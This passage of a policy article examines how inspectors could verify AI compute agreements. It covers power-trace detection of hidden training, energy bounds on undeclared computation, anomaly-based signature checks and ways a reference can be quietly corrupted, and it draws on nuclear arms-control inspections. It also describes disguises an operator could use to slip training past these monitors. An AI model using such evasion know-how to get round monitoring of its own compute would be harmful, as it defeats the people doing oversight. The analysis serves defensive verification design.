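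Kimpson and colleagues built the inference model themselves and have not checked it against measured traces. They made the test harder by giving inference more total power than training in the frequency range they search. They also gave inference no regular rhythm, which made the test easier and probably matters more, because the tracker is designed to detect a rhythm. If customers' requests or the software that schedules them often produced one, many windows without training would score above 0.91.

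The range of iteration frequencies is also uncertain. The simulated main runs have 0.5 to 1.5 iterations a second, while *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) gives a range of one to ten seconds per iteration, or 0.1 to 1 Hz. If a run takes more than about 3.3 seconds per iteration, its main line is below the range the tracker searches. The verifier could search lower frequencies but would need longer frames, because a 16-second frame covers fewer than two cycles at 0.1 Hz.

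Tests on one chip cannot resolve these questions. A single chip has no others to exchange results with, so its power hardly changes between the phases of an iteration. On the A100, power changed by only about 0.4 per cent between phases, compared with the 30 per cent drop in Ko and Zhu's model.

At a real site, the verifier could set the threshold from recordings made there, as long as both sides agreed that no AI training was running at the time. Kimpson and colleagues also plan to record real training on many chips with an external meter, but do not yet have the equipment.

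## Can a power meter tell how much was computed?

A rhythm in a site's power draw may show that it is training a model, but legal thresholds depend on how many operations the training took. The energy used gives only a rough estimate of that number, because the energy per operation varies a lot, even on one chip. In a study separate from their work on detecting training, Kimpson and colleagues measured 0.786 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation on an Nvidia A100. One megawatt-hour delivered to such chips could therefore power anywhere from 1.8 × 10<sup>20</sup> to 4.6 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations.

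### Why the cost of an operation varies

The operator controls most of the causes, and some matter far more than others.

| What the operator can change | Highest cost relative to lowest |
|---|---|
| Number format | 13.5 times |
| Values being multiplied | 1.88 times |
| Where the chip keeps the data | 1.04 times |
| Supply voltage | About 1.5 times (an estimate, not a measurement) |

Number format matters most, because multiplying 32-bit numbers takes far more circuitry than multiplying 8-bit ones. Newer chips offer even smaller formats. *Dissecting the NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture with Microbenchmarks* (2025) reports that one chip drew about 46 watts with 8-bit numbers and 17 watts with 4-bit ones.

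A chip's power use depends on its data because a circuit uses little energy if its input stays the same. *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (2022) found that energy depends less on the values themselves than on how they change from one row or column to the next. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes a test in which an A100 drew 67 per cent more power and ran 4 per cent slower with random values than with a fixed value, so each operation used about 74 per cent more energy.

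Chips also use less energy per operation at lower voltages, which usually means running more slowly. According to *Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference* (2026), lowering an A100's power limit from 250 to 175 watts cut the energy used for inference by 23 per cent, so the same energy would cover 30 per cent more work. The weather also has an effect. Baker and colleagues note that Meta's training speed for Llama 3 varied by 1 to 2 per cent with the time of day.

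Power can also stay level while the amount of work changes. Heavy calculations push Nvidia's B200 chip to its limit of about 1,000 watts, and the chip then slows down to stay within that limit. Liu, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Joule is FLOP*, rewrote the program for a large matrix multiplication so that it moved less data around the chip. The new version used 5.6 per cent less energy and finished 5.2 per cent sooner, but a meter would have shown about 1,000 watts for both.

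A verifier has to infer the work from the energy used, which is much harder than predicting energy from known work because many different workloads use the same amount of energy. Given counts of what the hardware did, Liu and colleagues predicted a B200's energy use with an average error of 0.69 per cent. Assuming a fixed energy per operation instead gave an average error of 5.9 per cent and a worst error of 25 per cent.

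Power readings can still give a fair estimate of how much was computed if the operator cooperates. *Estimating LLM Training FLOPs on the Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* reports an average error of 4.5 per cent on a small single-board computer. *FLOP Around and Find Out*, a later paper by the same experimenter, covers 88 simulated training workloads on two V100s, an older data-centre chip. The median error was 12.9 per cent using power alone, and 10.4 per cent with a small neural network that also used data on memory and chip-to-chip traffic.

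These tests used one number format on each machine, and the experimenter had calibrated the estimator on similar workloads. Workloads designed to mislead the estimator raised its median error to about 25 per cent, and in the worst case it undercounted the computation by 41 per cent. One person designed both the estimator and the attacks, so a well-funded operator might mislead the estimator more.

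### A limit on undeclared work

Kimpson and colleagues instead ask how much undeclared work an operator could do without raising the energy total above what honest work might use. Their model is the relation between power and computing described earlier:

*P* = *rF* + *P*<sub>0</sub>,

where *r* is the energy per operation, *F* is the number of operations per second and *P*<sub>0</sub> is the overhead.

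Adding this up over a period gives the total energy:

energy used = declared operations × their average cost + undeclared operations × their average cost + overhead energy.

The verifier knows the total energy used and the number of declared operations, but not the energy used per operation or the overhead. To avoid accusing an honest operator, it has to accept any total that the declared work could explain at the highest plausible energy per operation and overhead. If the declared work and overhead actually used less than this limit, the operator could use the difference for undeclared operations.

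| Symbol | Meaning | Worked example | A100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *C*<sub>max</sub> | Operations the machine could perform in the period at top speed, in the declared number format | Any | 3.12 × 10<sup>14</sup> per second |
| *h* | Declared operations as a share of *C*<sub>max</sub> | 0.5 | 0.42 in the worst case |
| *r*<sub>high</sub>, *r*<sub>low</sub> | Highest and lowest cost of a declared operation | 1.6 and 1.0 pJ | 2.19 and 1.10 pJ |
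| *r*<sub>hidden</sub> | Lowest cost of an undeclared operation | 1.0 pJ | 0.51 pJ |
| Δ*E*<sub>0</sub> | Gap between the highest and lowest overhead energy | Enough for 0.1 *C*<sub>max</sub> undeclared operations | 41.2 watts × length of period |
| *γ* | Top speed for undeclared work divided by top speed for declared work | 1 | 2 |

The energy available for undeclared work is at most (*r*<sub>high</sub> − *r*<sub>low</sub>) × *hC*<sub>max</sub> + Δ*E*<sub>0</sub>. Dividing by *r*<sub>hidden</sub> turns this into a number of operations, and dividing by *C*<sub>max</sub> expresses that number as a share of the machine's capacity:

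energy limit = *h*(*r*<sub>high</sub> − *r*<sub>low</sub>) / *r*<sub>hidden</sub> + Δ*E*<sub>0</sub> / (*r*<sub>hidden</sub>*C*<sub>max</sub>).

The undeclared work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free:

capacity limit = (1 − *h*)*γ*.

The bound on undeclared work, *β*, is the smaller of the two limits.

In the worked example, the operator has declared work that uses half the machine's capacity. The range of energy per declared operation is 0.6 times the lowest energy per undeclared operation, and the overhead term is 0.1. The energy limit is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.4, and the capacity limit is 0.5, so *β* is 0.4. The operator could have done undeclared work equal to 40 per cent of what the machine can do in the period. If the verifier could narrow the range from 0.6 to 0.1 times that lowest energy, the energy limit and *β* would fall to 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.15.

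Declaring more work gives the operator more energy use in which to hide undeclared work, but leaves less free time on the chips. With 90 per cent of the machine declared, the energy limit in the original example rises to 0.64, but the capacity limit drops to 0.1. The operator chooses how much to declare, so the verifier should plan for the worst case, where the two limits meet. In this example, they meet at a *β* of 0.44, with about 56 per cent of the machine declared.

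### What the A100 measurements show

On the A100, the worst-case *β* is 1.16. It can exceed 1 because the chip's top speed for 8-bit integers is twice its top speed for the declared 16-bit work. This figure already assumes that the verifier can check the declared number format.

To find the range of energy use for declared work, Kimpson and colleagues ran the same matrix multiplication in 60 ways, varying the number format, the data and their location. The overhead ranged from 62.9 watts on a cold chip to 96.2 watts just after heavy work, and they widened the range to allow for measurement error. To find the energy use of undeclared work, they added known amounts of extra computation to ten-second windows and measured how much the energy rose.

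The figure of 1.16 is deliberately pessimistic. It combines the lowest energy use for declared work, the lowest overhead and the lowest energy use for undeclared work, and nobody has shown that a chip can achieve all three at once. It also uses Nvidia's published top speeds, and would be 0.91 with the speeds the chip reached in the tests.

Kimpson and colleagues therefore also tested how much undeclared work they could actually hide. They compared a run that did only the declared work with one that added undeclared work but used about the same total energy. The largest undeclared load that passed the verifier's test was 0.41 of the machine's capacity, and it passed only narrowly. The true worst case for this chip is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16.

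If the single-chip result held for a whole site, even the lower figure would let the operator of the 100,000 A100s described earlier hide 4.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in 37 days, about four times the EU threshold.

### What would tighten the limit?

The verifier can reduce *β* by learning more about the declared work or by making assumptions about the undeclared work. Each row of this table also includes the conditions in the rows above it.

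| Added condition | What it demands of the operator | Worst-case *β* |
|---|---|---|
| The verifier checks the number format of the declared work | Declare the format and allow a check | 1.16 |
| The verifier reruns the declared work and knows the chips' clock speed and where they kept the data | Provide the code and data, and let the verifier observe the chips' settings | 0.34 |
| Undeclared work costs at least as much as a measured AI workload | Hide only work of that kind | 0.071 |
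| The chips are never in a cold, idle state | Keep them loaded and ready throughout | 0.059 |

Re-execution lets the verifier measure how much energy the declared work uses, instead of allowing for every possible value. The result is still uncertain because the verifier's chips differ from the operator's. Measurements on three more A100s agreed within 2 to 3 per cent, and the *β* of 0.34 assumes an error of 0.05 pJ per operation. With an error of 0.2 pJ, which might be realistic for chips from different manufacturers, *β* would be about 0.54.

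Re-execution hardly helps if the verifier does not know the clock speed, and *β* stays at about 1, because the operator could have run the same work at a different voltage and used a different amount of energy. The chip could report its clock speed in a tamper-proof way, the facility could lock the clock speed, or an antenna beside the rack might pick it up from the chip's magnetic field. Kimpson and colleagues say none of these methods is ready to deploy.

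The largest proportional drop, from 0.34 to 0.071, comes from assuming that the operator wants to hide useful work. The undeclared operations that used the least energy in the experiment multiplied zeros, which is useless. Part of a real language model, running in 8-bit arithmetic on real text, used at least 2.53 pJ per operation, about five times as much. But Kimpson and colleagues do not claim that all useful work uses this much energy. A cheating operator could exceed the limit with a more efficient program, and a treaty cannot prevent that.

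The verifier could instead assume that any undeclared training uses 16-bit arithmetic. That would reduce *β* from 1.16 to 0.66, or from 0.34 to 0.23 with re-execution. The assumption is reasonable for the A100 but weaker for newer chips, which can also train models with 8-bit floating-point numbers.

Most of the remaining 0.059 comes from uncertainty about the overhead. If the verifier could measure the overhead through a trusted channel, *β* would fall to about 0.03. But even a small *β* allows a lot of hidden computing at a large site. At 0.059, an operator with 100,000 A100s could hide 10<sup>25</sup> operations in about nine weeks.

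### When the assumptions fail

All of these figures assume, as stated earlier, that the meter is trustworthy and that the declared work really ran. If the declared work didn't run, the limit is much looser. In the worked example, an operator who skipped the declared work could use the entire energy allowance for that work on something else. The energy limit would rise from 0.4 to 0.5 × 1.6 + 0.1 = 0.9, and the whole machine would be available for undeclared work. It is therefore essential to check that declared work ran, even if the verifier learns nothing about energy use from the check.

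The numbers may not carry over to a real site. All the chips tested were A100s, and the energy readings came from a counter on the chip. An outside meter would also register power conversion and cooling, which would make the overhead more uncertain and increase *β*. Kimpson and colleagues do not have a version of the bound for a whole facility, where the operator can choose how to spread declared work across thousands of chips.

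However, the bound uses only the total energy. Real chips cannot change their power draw or clock speed arbitrarily, so a verifier who modelled those limits could probably learn more from the second-by-second trace.

### Could a treaty convert megawatt-hours into FLOP?

A treaty clause that limited computing through an energy cap would be unsafe on its own. Suppose a treaty banned training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations and enforced the ban this way. Assume that every chip is an A100, all work uses 16-bit arithmetic and the meter covers only the chips.

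| Conversion rate in the treaty | Energy cap | Operations possible under the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 1.10 pJ per operation | 31 GWh | 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> to 10<sup>26</sup> |
| 2.19 pJ per operation | 61 GWh | 10<sup>26</sup> to 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> |

The low rate could put an honest developer in breach at half the permitted computing, while the high rate would let a developer whose operations use little energy do twice the permitted amount. A rate in between could produce both errors. The treaty would also need a different rate for each type of chip, and would have to specify whether recalculated results count, since they use energy but the EU lets developers leave them out.

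Energy readings are more useful for ruling things out. At the lowest energy per operation used in the bound, 0.51 pJ, 10<sup>26</sup> operations take about 14 GWh. If a site's A100s used less than that, they almost certainly did not exceed the limit. A total higher than the declared work could explain would justify an investigation. A reading between the two would be largely inconclusive, and the treaty should not let an operator present it as proof of compliance.

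Meters can also help the verifier count GPU-hours. Baker and colleagues write that there is "no simple way to deduce an AI chip's rate of computation", because chips may run at anywhere from less than 1 per cent to about 90 per cent of their top speed. The verifier can more easily tell whether a chip is active, for example with a meter on the unit that supplies power to each server, and can then compare the active hours with the hours the declared work should have taken.

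Suppose the verifier has confirmed 10<sup>24</sup> operations of declared work on chips with a top speed of 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second. At 50 per cent of top speed, the work should take about 556,000 GPU-hours. If the meters show 700,000, the operator must explain the other 144,000. At 40 per cent, the work would take about 694,000, leaving only about 6,000 unexplained. Baker and colleagues suggest assuming efficient operation, so that nobody can hide work by claiming the declared job ran slowly. To avoid penalising honest operators with poor software, they would base the assumption on what is achievable in practice and offer technical help.

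A power reading might also narrow a chip's activity to what Baker and colleagues call a "menu of options", such as one number of operations if it was training and another if it was running inference. The operator would then have to produce the results of one of these options to show the verifier what the chip had done.

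## How can the parties agree on what permitted activity looks like?

The classifiers described earlier learn what training looks like and search for it. A verifier can also record the work an agreement permits and flag anything that looks different. In the version Scher and Thiergart proposed in 2024, the operator runs its usual jobs while an inspector reads the code and records signals such as power draw. The inspector needs to see code again only if the signals stop matching the recordings or the usual jobs change. Kimpson calls this a signature check.

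A signature check needs no examples of cheating, which is an advantage because classifiers can miss disguises they have not seen. In Rahman and Tajdari's study, one disguised form of fine-tuning cut the detection rate to 43 per cent. A signature check should also be harder to evade, since hidden training has to look like the declared jobs rather than just unlike training.

The drawback is that the recordings come from the operator's chips, and the operator decides what runs on them. Baker and colleagues suggest recording the permitted work on the verifier's chips instead. The verifier would then have to show that two different machines produce the same signature for the same work.

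### Testing a signature check

In November 2026, Kimpson published a test of a signature check that used external sensors, having found no earlier test of this kind. A probe clamped to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 measured the current about 200,000 times a second for a total of 23.4 hours. The chip ran a small language model with 168 million parameters. The declared work consisted of prefill, in which the model reads a prompt; decode, in which it generates an answer; and idling.

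Kimpson cut the recordings into five-second windows and described each one with 25 features, such as how its fluctuations were spread across frequencies. An algorithm called an isolation forest then scored each window by splitting the data at random and counting how many splits it took to separate that window from the rest. Unusual windows take fewer splits to separate, so they get higher scores.

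The reference used two separate sets of recordings, both containing only declared work. Kimpson trained the forest on the comparison recordings to model normal activity, then set the threshold so that 5 per cent of windows in the threshold recordings scored above it. An alarm started when three out of five consecutive windows were above the threshold.

Kimpson tried five ways of hiding training, including alternating it with inference, running both at once and varying the timing of training steps. The reference contained no examples of these methods.

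| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Windows of hidden training | At least 99.9% flagged for every disguise |
| Short episodes of training between stretches of inference | All 188 detected, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds |
| Windows of declared work | 0.6% of decode and 0.1% of idle flagged |
| Continuous monitoring of declared work for 8.8 hours | One alarm |

The detection results are strong, but the false-alarm rate is uncertain because the chip was decoding for only 28 minutes of the 8.8 hours and idle for the rest. The check raised no alarms in those 28 minutes, but that is consistent with a true rate of about six an hour.

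Kimpson also trained classifiers for comparison. One trained on the same chip's declared work detected hidden training nearly as well, but raised three false alarms in the 28 minutes of decode. Another, trained on recordings of other jobs on the same chip, flagged only 0.6 per cent of windows when training and inference ran side by side at full speed, and wrongly classified all the prefill as training. Knowing the declared work therefore seems to matter for both methods.

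### Loud and silent failure

Suppose the operator declares decode and idling, but the inspectors record only decode. When Kimpson tested a decode-only reference, the monitor's alarm was on for 99.97 per cent of the time the chip was idle. Kimpson calls this a loud failure. The monitor is useless, but the verifier can tell from the constant alarms that something is wrong.

In a silent failure, the monitor misses hidden training and raises no alarm on declared work, so it appears to work. This can happen by accident or because the operator trains a model during the recording.

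| Fault in the reference | Effect on hidden training | Effect on declared work | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle missing from both sets of recordings | Still flagged | Almost constant alarms when idle | Loud |
| Idle in the threshold recordings only | All 188 episodes missed | No alarms | Silent |
| 90 seconds of training in the threshold recordings | Side-by-side training missed | No extra alarms | Silent |
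| About four minutes of training in the comparison recordings | Full fine-tuning missed | No extra alarms | Silent |

Adding only 90 seconds of training to the threshold recordings is enough to put side-by-side training below the threshold, because Kimpson set the threshold so that the top 5 per cent of windows would exceed it. The recordings contained 340 windows, or about 28 minutes. Ninety seconds of training adds 18 windows, making 358, and 5 per cent of 358 is about 18. Training scores higher than declared work, so the added windows fill the top 5 per cent and raise the threshold to their level. Side-by-side training scores slightly lower than ordinary training, so it falls below the new threshold.

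Idle data has the same effect if the forest was not fitted to treat it as normal. Its high scores raise the threshold, so AI training scores below the threshold and is not flagged. This can happen without anyone cheating, when the inspectors have recorded the idle workload but used it to set the threshold instead of to fit the forest.

### Making a reference the verifier can trust

Because so little training can corrupt a reference, the verifier has to control the recording. Scher and Thiergart point out that an inspector who reads the code may not be able to tell whether the same code is running. The verifier could load the declared jobs itself, or rerun some of them on trusted equipment. It cannot rely on an existing classifier to screen the recordings. When Kimpson tried a classifier that Gargiulo and Kulp had strengthened against cheating, the classifier labelled all the declared prefill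 as training.

The recordings should also cover several days. Kimpson built a small reference from ten windows of decode, spread over about four minutes. It flagged 29 per cent of the same work on other days. It also flagged 11 per cent of the rest of its own session, so some of the error came from having so few windows. The full reference, which covered several sessions, flagged 0.6 per cent of decode on a new day.

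The verifier then has to test the monitor on work it knows is training. Testing with ordinary training would immediately expose the monitor with the misplaced idle recordings, which flagged only 0.17 per cent of it. It would not expose the monitor with 90 seconds of training in its threshold recordings, which still flagged more than 99 per cent of ordinary training but missed all the side-by-side training. The tests therefore have to include training that closely resembles the declared work. They should also include declared work that is not in the reference recordings, to check that the monitor does not flag it.

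AI companies change their models and software often, so the agreement needs a rule for adding workloads. The operator could give notice of a new job, run it in front of an inspector and wait for the verifier to repeat the tests before running it at scale. The new recordings would have to go into the comparison set, since adding them only to the threshold set could leave the monitor unable to detect violations. A long wait would be expensive for a company that updates its software every week, so the parties could allow new jobs to start at once if the operator keeps enough data for the verifier to rerun them later.

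The verifier also needs the right to refuse when an operator asks to add a program to the permitted work. The operator might propose a program that trains a model and then discards the result, like the one described earlier. Kimpson's check flags such a program, but if the parties accepted it as permitted work, real training would probably pass too. A similar problem arises at sites allowed to fine-tune models. When full fine-tuning made up 7 per cent of the comparison recordings, the monitor missed a separate full fine-tuning run entirely. A signature check is therefore better suited to sites where the agreement prohibits all training.

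### An alarm means "undeclared"

An alarm from a signature check means only that the chip did something not in the reference. When Kimpson ran undeclared programs that had nothing to do with AI, the monitor was in alarm 99.8 per cent of the time. A higher score is not stronger evidence of training either, because open training, hidden training and non-AI work all scored between 0.66 and 0.71.

Permitted activity is easier to define if the agreement requires the operator to declare every workload. Any undeclared work then breaks the rules, whatever its purpose, though the cause may be an honest mistake or an urgent repair. Declaring everything would be manageable at a site that serves a few models, but much harder at one that rents chips to thousands of customers.

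### Templates for nuclear warheads

Arms-control researchers have worked on a similar problem for decades. If a state promises to dismantle nuclear warheads, inspectors need to know that the objects it presents are real warheads, but the state will not let them see the design. Yan and Glaser compare two solutions in *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament*.

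An attribute test checks properties that the parties have agreed on. One Russian system tested whether an object contained plutonium, whether there was more than 2 kg of it, and whether the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 was below 0.1. A template test compares the object's radiation with a recording from a warhead that both sides accept as genuine. The parties then have to agree only on how closely the two must match, not on what the values should be.

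Yan and Glaser report that specialists generally consider templates harder to cheat and well suited to large numbers of identical items, while attributes suit a mixture of types. A template can also be simple. *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and colleagues, 2020) describes a US system that identifies an item with just 16 numbers. Its predecessor had been confirming the identity of plutonium components in containers at Pantex, a US weapons plant, since 1994.

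Kimpson's reference is a template for permitted work. The search for a strong line in a site's power spectrum, described earlier, is more like an attribute test, because it looks for one property that the parties could write into an agreement. The test needs no recordings from the operator, but the operator can defeat it by disguising only that property.

All template tests depend on the template being authentic, as *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) notes. If a state supplied a fake warhead as the template, its other fakes would pass the test. *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017) suggests taking a warhead at random from a deployed missile during a surprise visit. A state that depends on its missiles for deterrence is unlikely to have fitted them with fakes.

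An AI verifier could similarly make its recordings without warning, while the chips are serving real customers. This would make it harder to prepare a false reference, but the evidence would be weaker than with warheads. A missile with a fake warhead is useless, whereas a chip can train a model while serving customers, as in Kimpson's side-by-side runs. The verifier would therefore still have to confirm that nothing else was running.

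Warhead tests also have to protect secrets. They normally use an information barrier, which hides the measurements and shows the inspector only "yes" or "no". Even so, according to *Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols* (2018), fear of leaks has prevented the practical use of warhead authentication for more than fifty years. The system at Pantex avoided this problem because the United States was checking its own weapons.

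### Telling an SS-20 from an SS-25

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a simpler reference measurement under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the longer-range SS-25. Both had the same first stage, and the United States worried that the Soviet Union could hide an SS-20 in an SS-25's sealed launch canister. FAS's *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* explains that the SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 one, so the neutrons leaving their canisters formed different patterns.

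A US team made the reference measurements at two Soviet bases in the summer of 1989. The *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions*, which the United States and Soviet Union signed that December, describes the procedure. The Soviet side presented nine canisters of the banned missile and nine of the permitted one, and the US side chose two of each to measure. Measuring both types confirmed that the detector could tell them apart, much as a known training run tests an AI monitor. The US side then chose one measured canister of each type to be opened, to check that it held the right missile. Both sides signed the results and kept a copy.

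At later inspections, the parties compared readings at up to 14 points around a canister with the SS-25 reference. The missile passed if every reading was within 50 per cent of its reference value; otherwise, the Soviet side had to open the canister. For example, if a reference value was 40 neutrons per second, any reading from 20 to 60 was acceptable.

A tolerance as wide as 50 per cent was acceptable because the test only had to distinguish one warhead from three. Inspectors could also resolve a false alarm by looking inside the canister. Even when every canister passed, they could choose one to have opened. If one of nine canisters held an SS-20 that had passed the neutron test, the inspectors would have an 11 per cent chance of finding it.

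AI inspectors have no equally simple way to resolve an alarm. Missile inspectors can open a canister and see the missile inside, but a finished computation leaves nothing to examine unless the operator has kept the code and data needed to run it again.

Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* argues that AI has no signal comparable to the missiles' neutrons, because nothing measurable from outside reveals whether a model would escalate a conflict. This is a good objection to using power readings to enforce rules about a model's behaviour, but it applies less to rules about how operators use their chips. The article itself suggests monitoring computing resources.

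The INF detectors also show that the meaning of a reading depends on the agreement. Sandia, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, designed the American detectors to distinguish permitted missiles from banned ones. According to Sandia Lab News, the parties to two later treaties, START and New START, approved the same equipment for confirming that objects declared non-nuclear really were. Inspectors still measured neutrons, but they now checked that there was no significant signal.

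### Trusting the instrument

The INF procedure also dealt with each side's suspicions about the detector. The US side had to bring three identical sets of equipment, and the Soviet side chose one to buy and study. The Soviet side then had 30 days to say whether it would allow that type of detector in inspections. It could also partly dismantle the other two sets, without damaging them and with US representatives present. The US side could then test them again. Between inspections, the detectors stayed on Soviet territory in sealed US containers, in a store that could be opened only with both sides' keys.

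Because the Soviet side chose which set to keep, the US side could not safely hide a spying device in the others. The seals and the second key made it hard for the Soviet side to alter the detectors unnoticed. The probe in Kimpson's experiment is a simple coil around a cable, and the parties could use almost the same procedure for it.

The computer that analyses the readings is harder to trust. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) points out that nobody can fully inspect the microscopic circuits in modern digital hardware. Its information barrier, made from analogue electronics, distinguished a depleted-uranium fake from a highly enriched uranium item. Another US project bought ordinary commercial parts without telling the sellers what they were for, then picked among them at random, which makes it harder to plant an altered component in the machine that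 will be used.

Joint design can build trust too, but it is slow. Russian scientists began developing their attribute system with help from two US laboratories under an initiative that ran from 1996 to 2002. They did not demonstrate it to a joint audience until 2009.

### Shared places to measure

Scientists from the United Kingdom and Norway avoided some of the secrecy problems by building a mock bomb with radioactive cobalt and sodium in place of plutonium, so both countries could test their equipment on it freely. Yan and Glaser propose a "universal test object" that laboratories everywhere could use to compare their systems. They also propose an international network of laboratories to develop these systems.

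An open AI model running on an agreed set of chips could serve the same purpose, and Kimpson's results suggest it would be useful. Kimpson retrained Gargiulo and Kulp's type of classifier on their published recordings, using fewer features and a lower sampling rate. It reached 91 per cent accuracy, compared with the 97 per cent Gargiulo and Kulp had reported. If both teams had measured the same jobs at the same facility, they could have found out how much of the gap was due to the instruments.

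Kimpson has already published recordings from a chip and sensors hosted by a company, Amodo Design. Publicly funded computing centres could supply data on a much larger scale. For example, Switzerland's Alps supercomputer has more than 10,000 Nvidia chips and was used to train Apertus, a model whose parameters and training data are public. A centre like this could publish power recordings with an exact account of what its chips were doing at the time, which a commercial AI company is unlikely to do. The recordings would come from operators that nobody suspects of cheating, but verifiers could still use them to calibrate meters and prepare test cases.

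A facility for checking secret workloads would need much more protection. Baker and colleagues' list of problems that still need research includes small computing clusters that both sides can physically secure and tamper-proof enclosures for servers. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that a mutually trusted data centre would take one to six years to develop. They suggest that on-site staff with limited outside contact could substitute for some of the missing technology.

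Even a trusted facility could not supply all the reference recordings for a signature check. The recordings depend on the operator's chips and software, so inspectors would still have to make some of them at the operator's site.

### From one chip to a data centre

Kimpson's experiment covered one small model on one chip, and a commercial data centre would be different in several ways.

False alarms would be the most immediate problem. If each of 100,000 chips raised one alarm every 8.8 hours, the site would produce about 11,000 alarms an hour. Combining evidence over time, as described earlier, would reduce that number but make short episodes of training harder to detect.

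Using one meter for several chips would reduce the number of alarms but make the reference more complicated. If ten chips share a meter and each can be doing prefill, decode or nothing, there are 66 possible combinations, even ignoring which chip is doing what. A company that serves dozens of models would have many more, and its load would change with demand. Kimpson did not test how quickly the recording work grows with the number of declared jobs.

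The safety margin was also narrow. The threshold was 0.629, and the hidden training that looked most like declared work scored as low as 0.658. When Kimpson resampled the recordings used to set the threshold, the threshold rose as high as 0.641. None of the disguises had been tuned to this monitor, and a well-funded operator that knew how it worked might be able to design one that scores below the threshold. The experiment also did not test the disguise that had worked best against Rahman and Tajdari's classifier.

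Large models could make hidden training easier or harder to detect. The rhythm described earlier is much stronger when training runs on thousands of chips than on a single chip, which could make it easier to spot. But a large model in commercial use receives prompts of widely varying lengths, so its permitted work would vary more than Kimpson's three activities. A reference that covered this work would be broader, leaving more room for hidden training to pass as normal.

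## Who may inspect, and what may they see?

Someone must enter the operator's building to record a reference, check a seal or count chips. An inspection right specifies who may enter, on what grounds and with how much warning, and what the host may keep from them. Arms-control treaties contain several versions of this right. The AI laws now in force mostly give regulators access to documents and models rather than buildings.

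### Kinds of inspection

A routine inspection does not require suspicion of a violation. Under the IAEA's 1972 model text, inspectors visit agreed points inside declared plants and read the plants' records. The text also caps the amount of routine inspection. For a plant that handles plutonium, the maximum is 30 × √*E* person-days a year, where *E* is the plant's stock or annual throughput in kilograms, whichever is larger. The 8,000 kg plant described earlier could therefore receive up to 2,683 person-days of inspection a year, or about seven inspectors every day. Because of the square root, the maximum only doubles for a plant four times as large. An AI treaty could base a similar formula on the number of chips.

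Continuous inspection suits a place where a violation could happen on any day. Under the INF Treaty, the United States could keep up to 30 inspectors at a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk, and the Soviet Union could do the same at a plant in Utah. They watched the exits around the clock and checked vehicles big enough to carry a banned missile, but they could not move freely through the factory. Network taps on the cables leaving a cluster apply the same idea to data.

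The IAEA can carry out special inspections on suspicion, but it has seldom used this power, and the best-known attempt failed. In February 1993 it asked to visit two North Korean sites that it suspected of holding undeclared nuclear waste. North Korea refused, and a month later it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

In a challenge inspection, the accusation comes from another party to the treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets any member demand an inspection anywhere on another member's territory. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 contains a similar right, but nobody can use it yet because the treaty takes effect only when 44 named states have ratified it. The United States and China are among those that have not.

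| Inspection | Trigger | Notice | Where inspectors may go | What the host can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine (IAEA) | None needed | 24 hours at plants with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, a week elsewhere, none for some random visits | Agreed points in declared plants | Reject individual inspectors |
| Continuous (INF Treaty) | None needed | None | The exits of one factory on each side | Keep inspectors out of the factory itself |
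| Special (IAEA) | The agency finds the state's information inadequate | As soon as possible after consulting the state | Extra places, with the state's agreement | Withhold agreement, though the agency's board can demand urgent action |
| Challenge (Chemical Weapons Convention) | Another member's request | 12 hours before the team reaches the country | Any location | Negotiate the perimeter and cover sensitive items, but not refuse |
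| On-site (test ban treaty) | Another member's request, approved by a vote | The team arrives within six days of the request | Up to 1,000 km² around the suspected explosion | Restrict access to areas of up to 4 km² each, but not refuse |

### Who can stop a challenge?

The two challenge procedures have opposite voting rules. The chemical convention's executive council has 41 members, and an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of them vote within 12 hours to stop it. Eleven members can therefore ensure that an inspection proceeds by not voting against it. Under the test ban treaty, an inspection needs 30 votes in favour from a council of 51, so 22 members could block one by abstaining. A powerful state with many friends could avoid inspection much more easily under the second rule.

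No state requested a challenge inspection in the first 25 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention. An accuser may have to reveal how it learned of the suspected site, and will look foolish if the inspectors find nothing. The right to request an inspection may still deter cheating, but no one can tell whether it does from a record with no such inspections.

The timetable would also need to change for AI. Under the chemical convention, the host can take up to 108 hours after the team arrives in the country to let it inside the perimeter, which makes five days with the 12 hours' notice. That is tolerable for a chemical plant, because traces of a nerve agent are hard to remove and inspectors can check vehicles leaving the site while they wait. A data centre's operator could stop a training run at once, and could send the model in the earlier example, which fills about a terabyte, over a 10-gigabit-per-second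 link in 13 minutes. An AI treaty would have to oblige the operator to preserve its logs and stored data from the moment of notice or, better, require network taps to be running already.

### Three inspections or seven?

A treaty between two rivals could give each side a fixed quota of inspections to use as it likes, since there is no neutral council to vote on each request.

The United States and the Soviet Union tried to agree on a quota of inspections in early 1963, during talks on banning all nuclear tests. Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year, and the Americans wanted seven, having earlier asked for about 20. According to an article in War on the Rocks, a defence-policy magazine, seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. Somebody therefore had to visit the site of a suspicious tremor, but each visit was also an opportunity to spy.

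As a hypothetical example of what the quota would have achieved, suppose seismologists could not explain 70 tremors a year and inspectors picked among them at random.

| Inspections a year | Chance of catching one secret test | Chance of catching at least one of five |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4% | 20% |
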